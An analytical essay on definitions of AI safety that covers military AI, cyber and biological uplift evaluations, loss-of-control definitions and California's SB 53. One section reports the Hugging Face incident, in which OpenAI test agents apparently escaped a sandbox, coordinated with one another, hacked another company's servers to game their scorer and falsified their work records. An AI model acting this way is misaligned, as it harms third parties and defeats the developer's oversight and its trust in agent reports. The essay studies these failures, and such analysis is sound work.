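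Autonomous weapons meet even the strictest definition of direct harm, but many military uses of AI do not. Software can propose a thousand targets and an officer can approve each one in a few seconds. The weapons are then not autonomous because a person decided on every strike, even if that person hardly ever disagrees with the software. Lavender, the Israeli targeting tool, raises this problem. Just Security notes that in the war in Iran, AI already automated or advised on parts of the process before and after a weapon fired, and that definitions built around the individual weapon may miss this.

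American doctrine is moving in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing the change. In it, the Pentagon expects a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a human monitors, and writes that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's description of current practice does not contradict the guidance, which concerns the future.

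The objections to autonomous weapons also go beyond injury and death. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) lists unlawful killings and indiscriminate attacks among the dangers, along with algorithmic bias and the loss of accountability when a machine breaks the law. Some critics would object even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, because they think a person should make any decision to kill. That objection is about legitimacy, which is usually considered part of AI ethics. A definition of AI safety that counts only casualties would exclude it, and a weapon that reduced casualties would have to count as an improvement.

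### Treaties and exemptions

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on new rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five that voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

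The convention's members met in Geneva the following month. Brazil and six other countries proposed starting to negotiate rules, while Human Rights Watch and two other campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to write a binding protocol. The meeting ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement than either proposal. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to begin treaty negotiations. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker wording.

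General AI laws tend to exempt autonomous weapons, even though these are the plainest case of AI systems killing people. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The reason given in the preamble is that international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force, but the talks in Geneva have not yet produced a binding rule. A company that sells the same system for police or civilian use must still comply with the Act. Some American state laws on catastrophic AI risk also exclude lawful activity by the federal government.

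### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's attempt to limit military use of its AI model, Claude, by contract ended in court in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these limits by technical means or directly see how the military used the model.

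In the autumn of 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. It objected to surveillance partly because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Amodei, the company's chief executive, said Claude was not safe for either use. The narrow definition of AI safety covers the concern about weapons but not the one about surveillance, because surveillance injures nobody.

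Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but told Anthropic to agree within three days or be designated a supply-chain risk. The government normally uses that label to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using emergency powers to force the company to supply its model without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

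The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the two prohibited uses, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier constraining military action. Government lawyers added that the restrictions could create uncertainty about how the Pentagon could use Claude and might disable systems during an operation, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation.

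The courts have since disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She called the measures "illegal and baseless", but said the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law, by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks, whatever the company's motives.

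On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. Both Anthropic rulings concern the government's powers over a supplier, and neither depends on whether a language model can choose targets reliably.

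"All lawful uses" also permits more than it may appear to, because no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 is department policy, which the department can rewrite. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. A supplier that accepts the clause therefore relies on the general laws of war and whatever policy the department has at the time. Supporters can answer that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights.

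### Cyber-attacks

The Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy exempted cyber weapons, and Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations. One reason to treat cyber weapons differently is that cyber-attacks rarely kill anyone. An attacker typically finds a weakness in a computer system, gets in, moves between machines and then steals, locks or destroys something. AI can help with a single stage, such as finding flaws in software, or an AI agent can attempt the whole sequence.

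Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure the second possibility. An agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. An agent that writes good attack code may still lose track of its plan, and a test of separate skills could miss that weakness. In this simulation, the agent has to use what it learned at one step, such as a password, several steps later.

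AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared models released over 18 months. When each model could process the same amount of text, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Models also got further when allowed to work for longer, so an attacker can get better results by using more computing power, without extra skill. In April 2026, AISI reported the first complete success, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 when Opus was allowed to work for longer.

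The simulation is easier than many real targets because nobody defends the network while the agent works, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had some access, but that the test could not establish whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulation also measures control of a network, which is a hazard, but doesn't include patients or factory workers who could be harmed. A success rate of 3 in 10 is therefore weak evidence of how many people an attack would hurt.

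Most of the damage from real cyber-attacks is economic. NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, halted container terminals and factories around the world, and Wired reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in losses. Few people would call NotPetya or the break-in at Hugging Face a mass-casualty event.

Patients can die when a cyber-attack interrupts their medical care, but it is hard to establish that the attack caused the death. In 2020 ransomware disabled the university hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city, where she died. Prosecutors considered a homicide case but dropped it because they could not show that the delay had been decisive. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. A year later, managers at King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had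 died during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Neither attack is known to have depended on AI.

The London case would probably count as a direct harm under the material contribution test, but the Düsseldorf case probably would not. If AI had helped with either attack, it would also matter whether the criminals could have managed without it. They evidently could in 2020 and 2024, which is one reason some people think AI only amplifies existing risks. But amplification can still matter a great deal. If agents let one criminal group attack fifty hospitals in the time it now takes to attack one, more patients will wait too long for treatment.

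The same reasoning applies to power grids and water supplies, where a long failure could kill many people who need heating, clean water or electrical medical equipment. This is the best reason to include cyber-attacks in a definition about injury and death, but it applies to a fairly small group of targets. The definition lists cyber-attacks in general, and people who use it often also have bank fraud and data theft in mind, even though its restriction to injury and death excludes them.

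### Biological threats and uplift

Biological threats are the reverse of cyber-attacks in this respect. The harm would certainly be physical and could be enormous, but a model that only produces text cannot infect anybody. Someone has to acquire materials, do skilled laboratory work and release the result, and may fail at any stage. The risk from the model is its uplift, which in its simplest form is the difference between two chances of success:

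uplift = P(success with the AI system) − P(success without it)

A person without the AI model still has textbooks, search engines and other AI models. How much the model adds also depends on the user's expertise. A beginner may gain a lot from patient explanations that an experienced virologist does not need, while the virologist might gain more from a model that can solve new research problems. There are far more beginners, but experts could probably do more damage.

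A very small uplift can matter if the possible harm is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would try to cause an epidemic, that each success would kill 10,000, and that a model raises each person's chance from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The expected number of additional deaths is 1,000 × 0.0001 × 10,000, or 1,000. No practical experiment could detect such a small change, so researchers have to study easier tasks in which more people succeed and then judge what the results imply for the real danger.

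The largest such experiment is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together represent part of a virologist's work. The main outcome was the share who completed the core sequence of tasks.

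In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed it, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the group without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

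The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. So few people finished in either group that a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the completion rate more often than not. It also tested beginners, so it does not show how much AI helps trained biologists. Still, it measured practical laboratory work, whereas most earlier evidence came from written questions, which models answered very well, and knowing the answer to a question about a procedure is evidently not enough to carry it out.

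The models in the trial are now more than a year old. For newer ones, the main public evidence is in system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. In its February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treats the model as "High" in biological capability. This level is for models that could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and it triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI applies the label as a precaution, so it does not mean that the company has seen beginners succeed with the model's help.

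OpenAI's choice of baseline also affects the result. Its safety policy compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, whereas Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet of 2025. A model could therefore give meaningful uplift by OpenAI's standard and little by theirs, even if both agreed on what it can do. The advantage of OpenAI's older baseline is that it is fixed. If developers compared each model only with its predecessor, each increase in uplift could look small even as the total became large.

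Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two dangers separately. The first is that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make known weapons. Anthropic assumed it might and applied strong safeguards. The second is that the model could significantly help expert teams with moderate resources make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic concluded that the model was not capable enough to give experts that much help, partly because it was weak at open-ended scientific judgment.

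Both companies are assessing their own products, which they want to sell, although they also draw on outside experts. Commercial interest could lead a company to understate a danger, while caution or a wish to seem powerful could lead it to overstate one. The tests mostly use written questions, plans and simulated tasks, the same kinds of evidence that suggested a large effect before the laboratory trial failed to find one. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap between good written advice and successful laboratory work, but only another trial with real laboratory tasks could measure by how much.

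## Loss of human control

The narrow definition of AI safety lists loss of control alongside autonomous weapons, cyber-attacks and pathogens. Those three are ways of hurting people, whereas loss of control is what engineers call a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm but doesn't have to. For example, an AI agent could escape its developer's control and do no harm beyond adding to an electricity bill.

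### Three definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control narrowly. One or more general-purpose AI systems must be operating "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. A stolen model run by the thief would not count, because the thief controls it. An escape that the developer could reverse the next day at little cost would not count either.

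This definition sets no minimum amount of harm, although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) interprets it as covering only catastrophic or existential risks. A program that had copied itself onto thousands of forgotten servers might be extremely expensive to remove but hurt nobody. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that a permanent loss of control would not always lead to catastrophe.

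The European Union's test is easier to meet. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most capable models can follow to comply with the EU AI Act. It describes risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without specifying which humans. Because of the word "reliably", a model that ignored one shutdown command in fifty would arguably qualify. The loss of control can also be temporary, because the chapter treats difficulty of reversal as something that contributes to a systemic risk but does not require it.

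California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one route to catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The law also uses "loss of control" to describe incidents that developers must report, but never defines the phrase.

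Suppose a user tells an agent to hide its activity from the company that built it, and the agent does so. Read literally, SB 53 covers this if enough people could be hurt, because its wording is "developer or user" and the agent has evaded its developer. The Safety Report's definition does not, because it requires an agent to be outside *anyone's* control, and this one still obeys its user.

| Definition | Who loses control | Over what | Must the loss last? | Minimum harm |
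|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Everyone | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Yes, unless regaining control is possible but extremely costly | None |
| EU code of practice | Humans, not further specified | One of the most capable general-purpose models | No | No casualty figure, but the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market |
| SB 53 | The developer or the user | A frontier model | No | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

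Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organisation Apollo Research, compared the EU code with the previous edition of the Safety Report and found the same disagreement over whether people can regain control. They also cite a bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Its definition would cover any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, which includes many ordinary software failures. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions will lead people to raise false alarms over minor events, so they propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can eventually contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

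### Hazard and harm

Stix and colleagues note that "loss of control" in aviation can mean that an aircraft deviates from its intended flight path. Pilots sometimes regain control and land everyone safely, but if they do not, the crash kills people.

An AI system that has escaped human control still needs some means of injuring people, such as firing a weapon, shutting down a power grid or helping someone make a pathogen. Loss of control therefore overlaps with the other routes to harm, and an escaped system that attacked a grid would fall under two routes at once. The other routes do not always cause injury either, since a cyber-attack may only expose some email addresses. But a cyber-attack is done to a target, whereas a system can be out of control without affecting anyone.

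One can separate the two steps:

P(injury through loss of control) = P(loss of control) × P(injury, given loss of control)

The second factor depends heavily on where people deploy the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three relevant features: how critical the connected systems are, what resources the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. In an invented example, two copies of a model each have a 1 in 100 chance of escaping control. One sorts holiday photographs, and if it escapes, it has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of injuring somebody. The other helps to run a power grid, and if it escapes, that chance is 1 in 100. The overall risk of injury is therefore 1 in 100 million for the first copy and 1 in 10,000 for the second.

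Some safety engineers classify loss of control as a harm in its own right. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies a standard method of hazard analysis to AI companies. The method starts from "losses", the outcomes that stakeholders consider unacceptable. The paper takes AI developers and their executives as the stakeholders, and lists the loss of human control over a company's infrastructure or code alongside lost revenue and reputation. That is reasonable from the company's point of view, because control of its own computers is something it values. Under a definition restricted to injury and death, however, loss of control matters only because it might lead to those harms.

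### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face began with a test in July 2026 of how well two OpenAI models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet, and disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. By mistake, some of the exercises had no legitimate solution.

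OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour back to May. An agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents to upload the file. Others found such notes and left their own. In late June, agents in an earlier round of tests gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. After the store crashed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Within about two days, agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

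METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, focuses on the following week in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents used flaws in Hugging Face's own software and login details that people had left exposed online to run code on 41 of the company's servers and download four private code repositories.

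The agents did all this to get a better test score. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their exercises, but in their reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not earned. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents expected, so the answers they already had would have passed.

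There were no known injuries, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Both accounts have limits. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information. METR believes the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says so. The investigators also had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called this automated analysis "very credulous" about the attackers' reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

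Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. The company could have ended the test at any time, but it noticed the suspicious activity only on 19 July, days after the attack had ended. The incident falls short of the Safety Report's definition, since regaining control was possible and, as far as is known, not extremely costly. It fits the EU code's definition much better, because OpenAI plainly could not direct the agents reliably. The models also evaded their developer, as SB 53 describes, but the known damage seems well below that law's threshold. The incident would probably count as a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* calls it the most serious documented loss of control over an AI system to date, which can also be true because earlier cases were milder still.

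Because the narrow definition covers the risk of harm, the escape counts as a safety failure if it could have led to injuries or made later ones more likely. Aviation authorities investigate near-collisions for the same reason. But if hazards count, there is no obvious place to stop. In May, one of OpenAI's agents tried to get past the company's network controls to finish a spreadsheet. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers, from sandbox escapes to fabricated results. A fabricated result on a coding task rarely endangers anybody. Deciding which of these events are safety failures requires estimating how likely each kind is to lead to injury.

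### A warning or poor security

People who see the attack as a warning cite the agents' behaviour more than the damage they caused. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) calls it the most severe example yet of misalignment, which means behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend. Hundreds of agents cooperated, some sacrificed their own chances for the group, and OpenAI repeatedly failed to notice even though the messages were close to English. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. People who supervise AI agents depend on such records, so this matters well beyond hacking. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, expects more such breaches, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during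 testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026).

In Breakthrough Journal, two writers who disclaim any special knowledge of AI describe the episode as a badly run test. Training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave the models impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, disabled its standard safeguards and relied on a poorly secured sandbox. Human hackers have used many of the agents' methods for decades. The writers compare such tests to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out where it fails. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Tolmo, told Geo News that his company's agents already achieved similar results without the latest models, which, if true, also means the danger is more widespread.

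The comparison with test flights is generous to OpenAI, because a test flight should stay over empty ground and this incident affected another company. The account of what went wrong in training is more convincing, but it explains the misalignment rather than ruling it out. The Safety Report describes how a model can become misaligned when developers give it a goal that only approximates what they want. A system that learned to get high scores by any means is a good example. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks, and CyberScoop reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

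The two camps disagree about whether ordinary precautions will be enough as models improve, and the timeline contains evidence for both views. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in May, and the staff on call let the test continue after the June alert. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, so part of the failure was human. But OpenAI fixed the flaws it found in early July, and agents found others within days. That suggests developers cannot rely on fixing each flaw after an agent has used it.

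Neither camp can conclude much about injury from the Hugging Face incident. The agents were pursuing test scores, and the published findings do not establish whether they would have gone ahead if the attack had put people in danger. METR wants future investigations to examine whether agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. This would help estimate the second factor in the formula, which is still almost unknown after the incident.

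### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control permanently without any AI system disobeying anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces human labour and judgment, institutions will need people less and have less reason to look after them.

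A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies and uses machines to keep order could ignore a strike or tax revolt that would once have forced it to compromise. Elections may continue, but voters who get their news and advice from AI systems may have less influence over what the choices are. Kulveit and colleagues expect such changes to reinforce one another, because economic power affects politics and culture, which in turn affect the economy. Each step could be voluntary and sensible on its own, since a company that refused to automate might lose its customers to one that did. The researchers argue that humans could lose influence in a way that is effectively irreversible, which they would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody attacked anyone.

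Definitions of loss of control differ on whether to include people passively ceding control to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control and leaves it out of its main discussion, which covers systems that actively undermine human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explicitly includes it. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects loss of control to emerge gradually as models gain influence over social and economic life.

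Much of the disagreement is about what people lose control over. The Safety Report, the EU code and SB 53 all refer to control over an AI system or model. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people lose control over their society, even though every system might still follow its owner's instructions and shut down on command. The owner of an automated company could switch its systems off, but the company would then go bankrupt, so that power would be of little use.

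The words "directly harm or kill" exclude this scenario even for someone who accepts that it is a loss of control. Losing political influence is not an injury. If people eventually died, perhaps because they could no longer earn a living or persuade a government to feed them, AI would have caused their deaths only through years of decisions by companies, voters and officials. No single system would have killed them, and no single developer could have prevented their deaths. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call this a structural risk, and other researchers might call it accumulative.

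A definition based on permanence could instead include gradual disempowerment. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), drafted by researchers at Chinese institutions, defines catastrophic and existential risks as widespread and difficult to reverse, with no casualty figure. However, the report puts slow effects on employment and education in a separate category.

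A defender of the narrow definition can reply that gradual disempowerment is speculative, and that tax, labour and competition law would address it better than tests of AI models. Human owners might also keep control of the machines, which would make the problem inequality among people rather than the disempowerment of humanity. These are serious objections, and nobody has yet found a good way to test the scenario. But the narrow definition includes takeover by a hostile AI, which is also speculative. The difference is that a takeover might kill people quickly, whereas gradual disempowerment might leave everyone alive but unable to change anything important about how they live.

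## How laws and company policies set the threshold of harm

The narrow definition of AI safety sets no minimum scale of harm, so a single death counts. Laws on the most capable models usually do set a minimum, but they also tend to include expensive property damage, which the narrow definition excludes.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, has become the model for other American states (the text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). In its findings, the legislature gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risk. The narrow definition of AI safety includes the same three routes to harm, plus autonomous weapons.

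### SB 53 clause by clause

A risk has to meet several conditions at once:

catastrophic risk = (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage) + a single incident + one of three listed kinds of conduct + no exclusion

The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's work on the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, though the model need not be the only cause. That work includes storing the model and using it internally, so the definition covers an unreleased model that thieves could steal.

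SB 53 sets no probability at which a risk becomes material. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills 51. The expected toll is 5 deaths a year for the first system and about 0.0005 for the second. Only the second system, though much safer, can pose a catastrophic risk under the law, and only if a court considers a 1 in 100,000 chance material.

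The law is most naturally read as counting deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough to meet the threshold. It does not define a serious injury. It also doesn't combine casualties with monetary damage, so an attack that causes 45 deaths and $950 million in damage meets neither threshold.

"Property" can be tangible or intangible, so it includes a burned factory and probably also stolen cryptocurrency or destroyed data. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count, however large. Lost sales, such as those of a business that closes for a month, are harder to classify. They arguably do not count, because the enacted text refers only to damage to, or loss of, property, whereas a July 2025 draft counted damage to "rights in money or property".

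All of this must arise from one incident, which the law leaves undefined, and the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of the following:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without "meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyber-attack or that, if a human did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
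- evading the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause covers more than the biological threats in the narrow definition, and it includes attacks that a person carries out. The clause on cyber-attacks and crimes covers only what a model does more or less by itself, so it doesn't apply if a criminal closely supervises a model while it breaks into a bank. The law doesn't explain how much supervision is "meaningful", so it is unclear whether the clause applies if the criminal types a single instruction and comes back the next day.

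The list of crimes is also hard to apply, because murder requires a guilty state of mind and nobody has settled whether a language model can have one. Almost any killing by an unsupervised model could be murder if the court imagines a human who did the same thing knowingly, but many of those killings become accidents if the imagined human knew only what the model had registered. The list omits manslaughter and arson. It includes theft "by false pretense," so AI agents that tricked people out of their savings could pose a catastrophic risk if the losses were large enough and counted as one incident. The same agents could trick millions of people into not voting without meeting the definition.

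The law excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model. This is a rough test of uplift. It excludes a recipe that the model copies from a textbook, but probably not one that it assembles from forty scattered papers while correcting their mistakes. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

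### Five incidents

Each of these invented incidents involves a frontier model. The definition concerns risks, so the question is whether a foreseeable and material risk of each incident would count as catastrophic.

- **Pathogen:** A terrorist follows a model's expert instructions and releases a pathogen that kills 5,000 people.
- **Supervised ransomware:** A criminal directs a model step by step as it locks the computers of several hospitals, and 70 patients die.
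- **Unsupervised cyber-attack:** An AI agent attacks a power company with nobody overseeing it. Twelve people die and the losses come to $1.2 billion.
- **Drug pumps:** Over a year, copies of a model slip out of their users' control in 60 hospitals. Each copy resets one drug pump and kills one patient, in 60 separate incidents.
- **Military strike:** The US Air Force uses a model to choose targets for a lawful strike that kills 80 enemy soldiers.

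| Incident | Large enough? | Listed conduct? | Excluded? | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Yes | Yes | Only if the instructions were already public | Yes, in most versions |
| Supervised ransomware | Yes | Probably not, because a person supervises | No | Probably not |
| Unsupervised cyber-attack | Yes, if more than $1 billion is property damage | Yes | No | Depends on the losses |
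| Drug pumps | Not if each death is its own incident | Yes | No | No, unless the deaths share one incident |
| Military strike | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No |

The ransomware result is the hardest to defend. Seventy people are dead and a frontier model carried out much of the attack, but the clause on autonomous conduct doesn't cover it because the criminal supervised the model. The law also refers to a model evading its developer's control, but here the user got round the developer's rules, so the attack doesn't qualify on that ground either, though someone could argue that the model evaded control by violating the developer's ban on ransomware.

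In the power company case, the 12 deaths don't affect the result because they are far below the threshold. If $900 million of the loss is ruined equipment and $300 million is lost sales, the result depends on whether lost sales count as property. If a criminal had directed the attack throughout, it would not qualify, for the same reason as the ransomware.

Suppose malfunctioning drug pumps kill sixty patients, each in a separate incident. The total exceeds the number of deaths the law requires, but the law counts only deaths from a single incident. If one faulty software update caused every malfunction, a court might treat the update and its effects as a single incident. Insurance disputes have raised the same question. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center fought over whether two planes hitting two towers were one occurrence or two,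 and the answer depended on the wording of each policy.

The strike is lawful federal activity, so the law excludes it. It would probably fall outside the definition anyway, since lawfully killing enemy soldiers in war is not murder. The exclusion would not cover an unlawful strike, but someone would still have to show that the model acted without meaningful human oversight or that another listed kind of conduct applied. If an officer approved each target, even in a few seconds, that could be enough to defeat the argument about oversight.

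### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed a year before he signed SB 53, had a wider definition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) requires "mass casualties" for a "critical harm" but doesn't give a number. For cyber-attacks and crimes by models, $500 million in damage, half the amount in SB 53, is also enough. A cyber-attack must hit critical infrastructure, but a "series" of attacks counts, and so does an attack in which the model only gives "precise instructions" to a human attacker.

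Under the bill, the supervised ransomware would probably have been a critical harm if 70 deaths count as mass casualties. The drug pumps might have qualified too, because the definition does not limit the harm to a single incident. A model's conduct could count if human oversight was "limited", even if it was not nearly absent, and the bill covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill also included a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. This would have let the law cover unforeseen dangers, but developers would have had to guess which ones it covered.

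The drafters tried other solutions in earlier versions of SB 1047. One version counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, which is close to a definition of uplift. The final bill replaced this with an exclusion for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Another version counted cyber damage from "a single incident or over multiple related incidents", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). SB 53 would be clearer if it had kept or expressly rejected a phrase like this.

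In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's choice of models rather than its definition of critical harm. The bill covered models that needed a very large amount of computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous, so the public could get "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model while ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

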